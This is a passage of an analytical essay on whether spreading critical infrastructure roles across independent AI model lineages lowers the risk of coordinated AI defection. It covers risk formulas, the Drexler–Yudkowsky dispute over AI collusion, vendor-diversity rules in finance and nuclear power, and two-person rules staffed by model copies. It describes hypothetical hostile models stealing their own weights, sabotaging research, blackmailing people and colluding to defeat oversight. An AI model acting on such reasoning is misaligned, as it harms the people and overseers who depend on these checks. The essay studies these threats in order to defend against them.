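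Nardo then supposed that all the models share a basic training process. With probability p, this process tends to produce models that defect. Otherwise, it tends to produce loyal ones. Each model departs from this tendency with probability ε (epsilon), independently of the others. When ε is zero, all the models are alike, as copies would be, and a larger ε makes them more varied.

If there are many models, the individual departures average out. The share that defects is then close to 1 − ε if the training process went wrong, and close to ε if it went right. Putting each share into the danger function and weighting the results by their probabilities gives

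P(takeover) = p·c·(1 − ε)^η + (1 − p)·c·ε^η.

Suppose that p is 0.2, c is 0.5 and η is 3. With identical models, the risk is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. As the models become more varied, the risk falls to 4.4% at ε = 1/3, then rises again. If η is 0.5 instead, variety raises the risk from the start, from 10% to 22% at ε = 0.1.

### Separating variety from extra defectors

These results overstate the cost of variety, because raising ε does more than make the models less alike. The average share of systems that defect is

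p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = p + (1 − 2p)ε,

which grows with ε whenever p is below one half. In the example with η = 3, the average share is 20% when the models are identical and 40% at the supposed best point. The formula therefore compares a uniform group of models with a varied group that has twice as many defectors.

The problem is easiest to see when the danger function is a straight line. The risk then depends only on the average number of defectors, so it should not matter whether they all defect in the same year or a few at a time. Yet the risk given by the formula rises from 10% when ε is zero to 13% when ε is 0.1, entirely because the average number of defectors rises.

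A fairer comparison holds the average fixed. Suppose that every lineage has a 20% chance of defecting, independently of the others, and that each runs an equal share of the systems. With c still at 50%, the risk is:

| Shape of the danger function | One lineage | Two | Five | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex (η = 3) | 10% | 4% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Straight line (η = 1) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
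| Concave (η = 0.5) | 10% | 13% | 18% | 22% |

These figures illustrate a theorem called Jensen's inequality. For any convex function d and any uncertain quantity x,

E[d(x)] ≥ d(E[x]),

where E is the average. For a concave function, the inequality points the other way. A single lineage makes x either 0 or 1, whereas a large number of independent lineages keep it close to its average of 20%. Spreading the roles over more lineages therefore lowers the risk if the danger function is convex and raises it if the function is concave. With a convex function, there is no point beyond which more variety does harm, as long as the added lineages are as trustworthy as the rest. Even the two lineages that a 50% cap would require, like the one the 2003 monoculture report proposed for operating systems, remove more than half of the risk in the convex case.

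The added lineages may be less trustworthy, because an operator that wants five lineages has to include its fifth choice. Nardo's original essay allows for this in an example where a developer has one fairly trusted type of model and nine suspicious types. There is a 20% chance that all ten types defect and a 20% chance that none do. In the remaining 60% of cases, each type defects independently, with a probability of 10% for the trusted type and 20% for each suspicious type.

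If the developer deploys only the trusted type and catastrophe is certain when every system defects, the risk is 26%. With a strongly convex danger function (η = 5), the best mixture gives the trusted type only about 19% of the work and lowers the risk to about 20%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from every type defecting, which no mixture can prevent. With a linear danger function, the same mixture would raise the risk to about 31%, because it shifts work from the trusted type to types that are more likely to defect.

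Adding a less reliable model can lower the risk if an attack needs both it and a more reliable one. Suppose an attack requires two roles, and an operator fills both with models from a single lineage that has a 5% chance of defecting. If the operator replaces one of them with a model from an independent lineage that has a 50% chance, the risk of a successful attack falls from 5% to 2.5%. If either model could carry out the attack alone, the same change raises the risk from 5% to more than 52%. Nardo therefore recommends investing in second-best training methods when they are likely to fail on different occasions than the best one does. A developer that relied on a single model would do better to perfect one method.

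### Arguments for a convex or concave function

Nardo thinks the danger function is probably convex, because a loyal minority could do a lot to prevent a catastrophe. Loyal systems could warn people about a conspiracy and save records before the conspirators deleted them. They could also try their hardest on tests of ability, which would reveal what other systems were hiding. Even if two systems accused each other and people could not tell which was lying, people would know they had a problem.

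In infrastructure, loyal systems would also keep their part of the service running. If one lineage in five stopped generating electricity, the other four could supply hospitals and water pumps while engineers dealt with it. Each sector needs the others to recover, so losing a fifth of everything would be much less than a fifth as bad as losing it all. This also suggests a convex function.

The arguments for a concave function concern irreversible harm that one hostile system could do alone. Such a system might leak dangerous secrets, blackmail someone or corrupt the training data for later models. It might also sabotage research, and Nardo suggests that corrupting 5% of the work could be enough to sabotage some projects. In the extreme case, a single system could help create a weapon that no number of loyal systems could stop. Nardo considers leaks, sabotage and blackmail the most serious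 of these dangers, but hopes that developers can limit them.

The function could also be a straight line. If a single decision determines whether there is a catastrophe, and people choose an AI system at random to make it, the probability of catastrophe equals the share of systems that would decide badly.

One reader of the essay doubted that a loyal half would help as much as Nardo supposed. The reader considered a hostile model that would succeed in stealing its own weights 30% of the time if it did all the work. If only one model is deployed and it has a 50% chance of being hostile, the risk is 15%. If a loyal model and a hostile one are both certain to be deployed and each does half the work, the mix lowers the risk only if it brings the hostile model's success rate below 15%. The reader thought that halving the hostile model's opportunities would make little difference, and that any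 benefit would have to come mostly from the loyal model helping to catch the hostile one.

If only the number of opportunities matters, the danger function is slightly concave. Suppose the hostile model has many opportunities, each with the same small chance of success. If all of them together give it a 30% chance, half of them give it 1 − √0.7, or about 16%, which is slightly more than half of 30%. A model that waited for the best opportunity would lose even less from having fewer. The function can be convex only if loyal systems do something useful or an attack needs many systems at once.

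Coordinated defection across several sectors meets the latter condition better than theft does, but some roles are exceptions. If the lineage that maintains the software for electricity, freight, payments and telephones defected, it might damage all four services even if the lineages running them stayed loyal. In that case, the share of hostile systems would understate the danger. The formula treats all systems as interchangeable, which suits a large company's software agents better than a country's control rooms.

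An operator can decide whether a mix would help without knowing exactly how the danger rises with the number of defecting lineages. Suppose that a total defection would cause a catastrophe half the time. Five equally trusted and independent lineages are then safer than one if the defection of a single lineage would cause a catastrophe less than about a tenth of the time, and the defection of two less than about a fifth. These limits lie on a straight line from zero danger with no defections to 50% with all five. If the real danger lies below the line, spreading the roles across lineages lowers the risk.

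Operators can also change the shape, raising η in Nardo's formula, by adding manual fallbacks, islands that can run alone and local stocks of fuel. These measures make it easier to survive the loss of one or two roles, even if they would not be enough after losing all five. They and lineage diversity therefore make each other more valuable, because diversity turns some total defections into partial ones that the measures can handle.

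### Whether hostile lineages would cooperate

Nardo's calculations assume that hostile systems from different lineages are as dangerous together as the same number of copies of a single system. Nardo considers this assumption cautious, because different lineages might have incompatible goals, expose one another's plans or find it harder to coordinate. Whether they would cooperate anyway is an older dispute between Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

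Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, rejected the common assumption that highly capable AI systems would inevitably collude. Drexler repeated the argument in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which compares conditions that help collusion with conditions that disrupt it:

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
| A plan that works even if some refuse to join | A plan that fails unless everyone joins |
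| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
| Free communication | A few limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | No shared knowledge of the situation |

According to Drexler, developers can easily create the conditions in the right-hand column, and often have ordinary reasons to do so. For example, a company that wants good answers may ask several different systems to propose them and others to look for mistakes. When any one critic can expose a deception, the deception works only if all of them join in. Drexler concludes that people could get trustworthy answers from a group of systems even if they trusted none of its members.

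Infrastructure fits these conditions less well than the systems Drexler had in mind, which answer questions and may have no memory of earlier ones. Controllers at neighbouring power stations have to exchange data all day. They make similar decisions repeatedly, and each can observe the effects of the others' actions on the grid. There may be thousands of instances but only three or four lineages, so there are few truly separate participants. A buyer can make the lineages more varied, but the controllers would still have to exchange data and make repeated decisions to run the grid.

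*AGI Ruin*, an essay by Yudkowsky published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the opposite view. If 20 superintelligences with different aims existed alongside humanity, Yudkowsky considers it the natural outcome that the 20 would cooperate with one another and leave people out. Each could gain from an agreement, and they could understand one another's code well enough to know which of them would keep the agreement. People could not take part because they cannot reason reliably about such code. Yudkowsky concludes that any group of sufficiently intelligent systems can probably behave like a single one, even if people set them against each other.

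Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put this more simply in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine a few children governing a city of sociopaths who are split into warring factions. The children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. The arrangement lasts only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

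In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI systems might come to trust each other by inspecting one another's minds, redesigning themselves so that others could verify their honesty, or jointly building a new AI to represent them all. They do not claim to know which of these would happen, but they predict that a world in which much weaker beings hold most of the property would not be stable, just as mice would not keep control of a city they owned on paper.

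### How different systems might reach an agreement

Wei Dai had already described a joint successor of this kind in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). If each system has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the system values it, two systems could combine their functions and hand control to a single agent that pursued the combined function. Dai thought this would let AI systems keep the peace among themselves without laws. This undermines the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that people might be safe if AI systems used the same laws with one another as with people.

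Dai also noticed, as a drawback for developers, that a system people can shut down or alter probably cannot merge with one that refuses such control. This might help an infrastructure operator, because the controllable system would be a poor partner for a conspiracy. But if merging helps AI systems compete, developers would have a commercial reason to give up that control.

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) questions whether AIs could coordinate by merging their utility functions or reading each other's code. AI systems increasingly look unlikely to have explicit utility functions, so saying that they could merge them may be no more useful than saying that people could merge theirs. Reading another system's code may be about as informative as looking at a scan of another person's brain. This is a strong objection to agreements that need proof of good faith, at least until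 someone can read a model's aims from its weights. It is a weaker objection to looser cooperation, which agents running on several OpenAI models managed in the July attack on Hugging Face by exchanging ordinary messages.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues for collusion without relying on code or mergers. It imagines a tribe that tries to play two rival colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet more often and understand each other's hints. By the time the tribe has made one offer, the powers have exchanged several better ones, and they agree to exploit the tribe together. On this view, the side that negotiates fastest gets the deal. In *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), Peter McCluskey describes one way AI systems might negotiate faster than people. They could send each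 other the internal representation of an idea directly, whereas people have to simplify it into words.

The colonial comparison is less one-sided than the essay suggests. Britain and France fought each other in North America for decades, each with native allies, though this did little to protect those allies in the long run. A reader who replied to the essay suggested that AI systems that care somewhat about people might form a coalition around that shared concern, as the Allies did in the Second World War, while the others formed a rival coalition out of necessity. This split could prevent a joint takeover, but people could still lose electricity if the two coalitions fought over the grid.

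### What the systems learn to want

In *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), Christiano looked for the assumptions behind the collusion argument. In his example, two AI agents can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns the thief one point. If the other agent interferes, it gains one point and the thief loses two. Each agent gains by stopping the other, so it seems no cookies will disappear.

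But if both agents steal every day and leave each other alone, each earns a point a day. An agent that interferes earns two points that day, one for its own theft and one for stopping the other's. If both are then deterred from stealing, it earns nothing more. Leaving the other agent alone is therefore at least as good as interfering if the game has at least a 50% chance of continuing each day. The designer could limit the game to one day, but the agents might then collude by making binding promises or predicting each other's reasoning. Each fix leaves another possible route to collusion, and Christiano did not know whether there was a last one.

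Christiano was still not convinced that collusion was inevitable, because whether models collude depends on what training rewards. A common training method adjusts a model to do better on each case it receives, taking the case as given. If stopping a theft earns a higher score today, the method pushes the model towards stopping it, even if that lowers its score tomorrow. A model trained perfectly this way would not sacrifice today's score for a long-term bargain. Christiano also mentioned ways to make collusion harder, including dividing decisions into small pieces and giving systems nearly opposite goals.

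However, Christiano accepted the concern for systems that pursue long-term goals of their own. People should expect a group of such systems to pursue some combination of its members' aims. He also acknowledged that training for immediate results might accidentally produce a system with long-term goals. An AI system that runs a power station for years, and plans maintenance months ahead, is closer to these cases than to a model that only answers the question it is given. Christiano's argument is therefore more reassuring about a narrow forecasting tool than about an agent that controls the whole plant.

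The disagreement about collusion matters most if every lineage is hostile. Hostile lineages may be able to agree among themselves, but that does not make a loyal lineage join them. In the example with five roles, an attack that needs all five roles requires all five lineages to turn hostile, so its probability stays at three in 10 million even if hostile systems cooperate perfectly.

If each lineage instead has a 90% chance of being hostile, all five are hostile 59% of the time, even if these chances are independent. If Yudkowsky is right that hostile lineages would cooperate, an attack that needs all five roles has a 59% chance of success. If Drexler is right and they would manage to cooperate only one time in ten, the chance is about 6%. When an attack needs any three of the roles and hostile lineages cooperate reliably, five lineages are worse than one, because the attack has a 99% chance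 of success rather than 90%.

Yudkowsky would probably also reject the assumption of independence. *AGI Ruin* argues that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right aims, and because every developer shares that ignorance, it would be a common cause of failure in every lineage. Drexler's reply would not require any lineage to be loyal, because the conditions that disrupt collusion are meant to work on systems that nobody trusts.

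Yudkowsky and Drexler also differ about how long such conditions would last. In an online exchange, Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak AI systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what people would do with them before stronger ones arrived. Drexler answered that people could use the weaker systems to plan and build strong defences in advance. Infrastructure operators will also want to upgrade their models. An operator who had chosen five lineages because they could not work together would have to test that again after every upgrade.

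## Vendor diversity rules and lineage requirements for critical roles

Few operators would pay for several model lineages, and retest them after every upgrade, unless a regulator required it. Regulators in finance and nuclear power already have rules against relying too heavily on one supplier or one design. But buying AI from two vendors may not protect a company against coordinated defection, because both vendors may sell models from the same lineage. For example, one might resell a developer's model under its own name, while the other sells a version of the same model that it has fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular job.

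### Financial rules

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It addresses disruptions and cyber incidents at technology suppliers, especially those that many financial companies share. Before signing a contract that supports a critical function, a company must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the company would have several such contracts with the same supplier or with "closely connected" ones. It must then weigh alternatives, such as using different suppliers, but does not have to choose them. The EU decided against strict caps on exposure to suppliers for the time being, because they might hinder business and restrict freedom of contract.

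Whether DORA would cover the shared model depends on how the two vendors obtain it. If both send their customers' requests to the developer's computers, the developer is a subcontractor. European supervisors count such indirect reliance when they decide which suppliers are critical enough to oversee directly. But if the developer has published the model's weights, both vendors could instead download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer then provides them no service, and the vendors need not have any business connection with each other. The company could probably satisfy DORA with these two contracts, even though a hostile disposition in the base model would reach the company through both vendors.

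Britain's rules apply to the suppliers themselves. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) traces them to a 2021 warning from a Bank of England committee about growing reliance on a small number of cloud companies and other providers. The Treasury can designate such a company as a critical third party, which puts it under the financial regulators' oversight. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and gives 13 July 2026 as the date their oversight began. They must follow resilience rules and send the regulators a self-assessment every year. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that a parliamentary committee wanted the government to designate the major AI providers as well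 by the end of 2026.

This oversight is meant to make widely used suppliers less likely to fail. It does not require a bank to divide its work between models, so a bank whose two vendors share a base model would not break any rule. Designating the model's developer would help against outages and break-ins, but much less against defection.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests ways to measure concentration among AI suppliers, such as each supplier's market share and the number of critical AI services that depend on one supplier or a closely connected group. It cites a British survey in which the top three model providers accounted for 44% of all the providers that financial companies named in 2024, up from 18%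 in 2022.

The same FSB report treats open-weight models as a way to reduce concentration. These models do make a bank less dependent on one company's servers and prices. But if ten banks each run their own copy of the same open-weight model, all of their AI comes from a single lineage, even though no outside supplier runs any of it. The report also considers AI systems whose aims differ from those of their developers or users, but finds specific indicators of this danger hard to identify.

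A later consultation paper, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), comes closer to the problem by warning that common models can make financial companies behave alike and worsen a market crisis, and that AI agents may collude. On suppliers, it advises tracking AI dependencies and planning for the loss of a provider, for instance by switching to another or doing the work manually. The paper does not restrict which model the replacement provider uses, and all its recommendations are voluntary.

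### Nuclear rules

American nuclear regulation addresses designs more than suppliers. A reactor's trip system stops the chain reaction by inserting control rods into the core. The rule 10 CFR 50.62 covers foreseeable disturbances during which the trip system fails. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, the regulator raised the problem in the mid-1960s and the industry resisted through the 1970s. Shutdown systems then failed three times in June 1980 and twice in February 1983, and the regulator adopted the rule in 1984.

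NRC's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* requires pressurised water reactors to have separate equipment that starts an emergency water supply and stops the turbine. This equipment must be diverse from the trip system and independent of it from the sensor's output to the device that finally acts. Boiling water reactors must have a diverse way to insert the control rods and be able to inject a boron solution, which stops the reaction even if the rods do not move.

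The rule has no requirement about who makes the equipment, so a plant could presumably buy both systems from one company if their designs differed enough. Buying the same design from two companies would not make the plant compliant. The reseller and the fine-tuner would therefore have trouble meeting such a rule.

The NRC's more recent *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) makes this clearer for software. It tells staff how to review digital control systems for hidden design defects that could disable several redundant parts together. Systems may be vulnerable if the redundant parts have identical designs or requirements, run identical copies of software, or depend on one another in ways nobody has identified. The reseller's model is an identical copy. The fine-tuned model is not, but it shares most of the original's design, so a reviewer would have good grounds to object to it. Reviewers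 would have to judge how much difference is enough. The NRC has published a method for scoring diversity, but the guidance warns staff not to rely on it alone because nobody has benchmarked it.

Even these rules are designed for accidents. The guidance uses "common-cause failure" only for failures caused by design defects, and it allows engineers to analyze them less conservatively than ordinary faults. In 2023 the NRC's commissioners also approved a policy that lets a plant use a risk assessment to justify having no diverse automatic backup for some functions. That may be sensible for defects, whose frequency engineers can at least try to estimate, but not for AI defection. The rules may loosen further, since the NRC proposed its most comprehensive revision of reactor licensing in decades in July 2026, with the aim of making licensing more flexible.

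### The Pentagon and its suppliers

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four train their own base models, so the Pentagon gained access to several lineages as well as several vendors. But having four suppliers does not limit how much of a given task one model may do.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the Pentagon required at least two factories to be able to make each critical electronic component, as the blogger prue (2025) recalls in *AI in Government*. This protected against a factory fire or a bankrupt supplier. However, the second factory often made the same chip under licence, so both versions would contain any flaw in the design. Two vendors of one base model would likewise satisfy such a policy while sharing any flaw in that model. The blogger also warns that contractors such as Palantir, which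 build other developers' models into their own products, could spread the same few models across many government agencies.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerns a different danger, that a supplier might use its control over a model against the customer's wishes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation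 under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Any developer that runs and updates its own model has similar power over it. This gives infrastructure operators another common cause of failure, because one decision by the developer can change every instance of a lineage at once. A spy or a hostile AI system inside the company might also be able to alter an update. An operator could protect itself by keeping its own copy of the weights and testing each update before installing it. But if the developer later found a hostile disposition in the model, it could not correct the copies it did not control. The Pentagon's remedy of excluding the supplier leaves the customer with one fewer lineage.

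### What a lineage requirement would say

As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have proposed a minimum number of lineages for critical roles. The nearest suggestions come from outside government. *Scaling Sameness*, by the Australian research group Gradient Institute, urges organisations to consider where their models come from when assessing risk. It also recommends that AI systems that judge other systems' work have "meaningfully different training lineages". An essay by prue argues that government buyers should insist on diverse AI, with the strictest standards for national security, the courts and essential infrastructure. Neither proposes a minimum number of lineages, a limit on any lineage's share or a way to test a model's lineage. A regulator would need all three, and a list of the roles they apply to.

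The list should include roles whose joint loss would be catastrophic, such as dispatching electricity and settling payments. It should also include pairs of roles that are supposed to protect against each other's failure. A control room and its backup should not share a lineage, and neither should an AI system and the one that checks it. The nuclear rule is a useful model because it covers the whole path from sensor to action. For an AI controller, that path includes the software that prepares its data, the cloud service it runs on and the tools that carry out its commands. Four lineages on the same cloud could stop together if the AI system managing that cloud defected.

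The ceiling on each lineage's share depends on how much a region can lose. Suppose a grid can still supply hospitals, water pumps and other essential users after losing 30% of its generation. It can survive the defection of any one lineage if none controls more than 30%, which requires at least four lineages. Surviving the defection of any two requires a ceiling of 15% and at least seven lineages. In general, if a region can lose a share L and must survive F defections, the ceiling is L/F. A regulator planning for many defections would soon run out of good models, so it would do better to raise L with fallbacks and local reserves.

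The ceiling has to apply to the whole region, because one lineage can control much of the region even when every company meets its own limit. Suppose a region has four utilities of equal size, and each splits its work equally between lineage A and a second lineage that none of the others use. Lineage A then controls half of the region's power. To detect this, a regulator would need a register of which model performs which role. DORA already requires financial companies to keep a register of their technology contracts, so a similar requirement for models would not be entirely new.

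A regulator would also have to decide when two models are related. Since relatedness is a matter of degree, a workable rule could grade the connection:

| Relationship between two products | How a rule could treat them |
|---|---|
| Same weights under two names | One lineage |
| Same base model, fine-tuned separately | One lineage |
| Separate base models, but a developer deliberately trained one on the other's outputs | One lineage unless tests show that joint misconduct is rare |
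| Separate base models with only public text in common | Two lineages, subject to the same tests |

Inherited traits can survive further training, as the liking for owls did through chains of ten models. This is a reason to treat fine-tuned versions of a model as one lineage, even though fine-tuning can change its behaviour a great deal.

### Proving descent

Inspectors who can examine the weights of two models can often recognise a shared base, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. A vendor could try to hide the connection by reordering a network's units, so the comparison would have to allow for that.

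For closed models, whose weights are secret, inspectors would depend on the developer's records, such as training logs, saved intermediate versions and lists of data sources. Developers have commercial reasons to keep these private, but they might accept an inspector who was bound to secrecy and published only whether two models had a common base. Training on another model's outputs would be harder to establish, because developers can do it unknowingly. Comparing two models' writing could help to catch undeclared links between them, but it would not prove where either model came from.

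Vendors can also replace a model after an inspection. The FSB's 2026 paper warns that suppliers may change the model behind a product without adequate notice. If one of an operator's two vendors switched to the other's base model to save money, the operator would have one lineage instead of two, even though its contracts had not changed. Some international banks already ask AI vendors for standard disclosures, require notice of changes and watch release notes for new AI features. DORA adds rights to inspect and audit suppliers of critical services. A lineage requirement could build on these practices, but a reseller may not know how the developer trained the model, so the developer would also have to be required to provide evidence.

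### The cost of second-best models

An operator that can no longer use its preferred model everywhere has to give some roles to a weaker one, and how much weaker depends on the alternatives. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Infrastructure operators are often slow to install updates, so a three-month lag may matter less to them than to a software company. However, benchmarks cover general abilities, and the gap could be wider for a specialised job such as balancing a power grid.

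Suppose that using a weaker model in half of a grid's control rooms adds $20 million a year in fuel and repairs but lowers the yearly chance of losing the whole grid from 1% to 0.5%. This is worth the money if losing the grid would cost more than $4 billion, which a long national blackout could easily do. However, an operator can measure the $20 million but can only guess at the half a percentage point. The FSB also notes that relying on too many providers makes a company's systems more complex and harder to manage.

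Policies with other aims can make a lineage requirement harder to meet. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They consider the models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. Suppose that five lineages are good enough for grid control and two of them are Chinese. A ban would leave three. If those three ran the whole grid, at least one would control a third of it or more, which would break a 30% ceiling on any one lineage's share. The operator could still comply by giving each lineage 30% and leaving the remaining 10% to people or conventional software.

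The ban may be right for roles where a single hostile model could cause a catastrophe. For attacks that need several lineages, excluding the Chinese models could leave the grid less safe, depending on how much one trusts the others. Operators that want to hold their own copy of the weights would also face a lag of about six months instead of three.

The chairs would also need a way to trace which base model a product comes from. One of their examples is the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, which has adopted a Chinese model. A contractor that buys from an American vendor may therefore be using a Chinese base model without knowing it, so a ban would work only if vendors had to disclose which models their products are built on. The same disclosures would give a regulator much of the evidence it needs for a lineage requirement.

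## Two-person rules when both persons may be one model

An operator that uses several lineages may still leave a particular decision to one of them. Banks, computer departments and nuclear forces use separation of duties so that no one person controls their most dangerous decisions. The strictest form is the two-person rule, which requires two people to act together. If AI systems take over both positions, the two signatures on an order could come from instances of one model.

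### How the rules work for people

In a bank, the clerk who enters a large payment typically cannot also release it, and opening a vault may require two managers acting together. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017) traces the two-person rule to finance, not to nuclear weapons.

The US standards agency NIST applies the same idea to computers in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces the control on separation of duties, which aims to prevent anyone from acting maliciously "without collusion". For example, staff who control access to a system should not also audit its use. A related control requires two authorised individuals to approve certain commands. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces NIST's advice to consider rotating the approvers, which makes collusion harder, and to weigh the danger of waiting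 for two approvals in an emergency.

For nuclear weapons, the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020) requires some critical components to be kept in "no-lone zones", where nobody may be alone. One approved method is to secure each entrance with two padlocks and ensure that no individual can open both. In missile silos, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in time, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

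Two-person rules work because of how people behave. Two people seldom turn bad together, and the Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* gives this as the general principle behind such controls. Anyone who wants to conspire must also sound out a colleague, who may report them. Each person can also recognise a wrong act by the other. An older U.S. Air Force instruction says teams escorting visitors should be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised acts.

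Criminals have sometimes beaten the two-person rule by coercing both people. In 1983 an employee at a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport told robbers which two guards each knew part of the vault's combination. The robbers threatened both guards and left with three tons of gold. In 2004 a gang took the families of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast hostage, and the officials let the gang take £26.5 million. Insiders also conspire willingly. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a database in which groups of insiders committed about 10% of the crimes. That share is too large for planners to ignore, though it doesn't measure how likely any one colleague is to join in.

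### What changes with two copies

If a model has a hostile disposition in its weights, both instances have it, so they can easily turn hostile together. Outsiders would also find it easier to corrupt two instances than two people. The Northern Bank gang had to control two households, but altering one update might be enough to corrupt both instances. Placing the keys far apart does not help either, because instances of the same model can be at both.

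Conspiring is also less risky for two instances of one model. A dishonest bank manager cannot be sure how a colleague will react, and asking could lead to prison. An instance may not need to ask, since copies in the matching games often chose the same answer without exchanging a message. It could also predict its copy's reaction by considering what it would do itself. This similarity can also keep copies honest. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time in Vaid's experiments, so two instances would probably both have refused to cheat, though the second would then have added no protection.

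People do not reliably report on each other either. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. Supervisors or coworkers had been worried about 97% of them beforehand, but their organisations ignored the signs. Replacing two people with two copies of one model therefore removes a protection that was already weaker than it looked.

Copies are also poor at catching each other's mistakes because, as Chen found, their errors are strongly correlated. A second instance may therefore accept a harmful order for the same reason the first proposed it.

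A second instance still has some uses. If an action requires two passwords and each instance holds one, a thief who steals only one password cannot take the action. The second instance may also catch an error that the first made because of random sampling, or because of a misleading document that only the first had read.

NIST's controls refer to "individuals" but don't specify whether two software agents count as two. An auditor could therefore easily mistake two instances of one model for a proper division of duties if the instances have separate accounts, passwords and job titles.

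### What a second signature is worth

Suppose each signatory has a 1% chance in a given year of being one that would put through a harmful order. The chance that two independent signatories both would is 0.01%. For two instances that share the disposition to do so, the chance stays at about 1%, and adding a third instance does not lower it.

If a person replaces the second instance and misses one harmful order in ten, the chance that a harmful order goes through falls to 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The person helps more than any number of copies would, because the person's mistakes have a different cause.

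The 0.1% figure assumes that the model gets only one try. If staff treat each refusal as a correction of an ordinary mistake, the model can keep submitting requests. With 20 bad requests, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and the yearly risk rises to almost 0.9%. The person's signature reduces the risk tenfold only if the first refusal of a suspicious order suspends the model until someone investigates.

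The reviewer may also miss more than one hostile request in ten. Someone who reviews 2,000 requests in an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds for each. If one request in a million is hostile, one arrives about every 500 shifts, and by then the reviewer has probably stopped expecting it. A hostile model would also make its request look ordinary, and it might write the summary the reviewer reads. If an order must go out within seconds, the reviewer can do little except approve it.

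Guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee seem to have lost the habit of checking alarms because so many were false. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters crossed four fences and set off several alarms. According to Bunn and Sagan, a new detection system had been giving ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and nobody checked until the protesters had spent some time hammering on the wall of a uranium store. Guards inside heard the noise and assumed it was construction work.

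Sandia National Laboratories' *Engineered Safety* (2015) is even more pessimistic about human checkers. Citing Joseph Juran's research on inspectors in the 1920s and 1930s, it says that a second checker generally brings a "small, almost negligible improvement" and that three checkers do worse than one. These findings concern checking for errors, whereas a two-person rule also deters deliberate misconduct. But a person checking an AI system that is nearly always right may also become less careful.

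### Sagan's warning about extra guards

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, examines how extra protection can backfire. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure.

One reason is that an added component can bring down all the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's comparison with aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep a plane flying when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures destroy the plane in this way. If each engine has a small probability p of failing and the plane can fly on one engine, a single-engine plane crashes with probability p. With two engines, the probability is about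 0.8p, nearly all of it from fires. With three, it is about 1.2p, which makes the plane more dangerous than one with a single engine.

An extra guard is similarly dangerous if the guard is an enemy. In 1984, after India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, received death threats, extra security staff came to her residence. Two of her bodyguards, one a long-standing favourite and the other new, then assassinated her. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

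Sagan gave two further reasons. People may work less carefully when they expect others to do the job, which he called social shirking. They may also take more risks because they feel safer. Sagan thought people took such risks before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. A critical joint in its booster rocket had two seals, and engineers feared that cold weather would impair the first. Four senior managers at the rocket's maker dropped their support for a delay when an official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold impaired both. Other writers blame political pressure to launch, or a culture at NASA that had come to accept abnormal risks.

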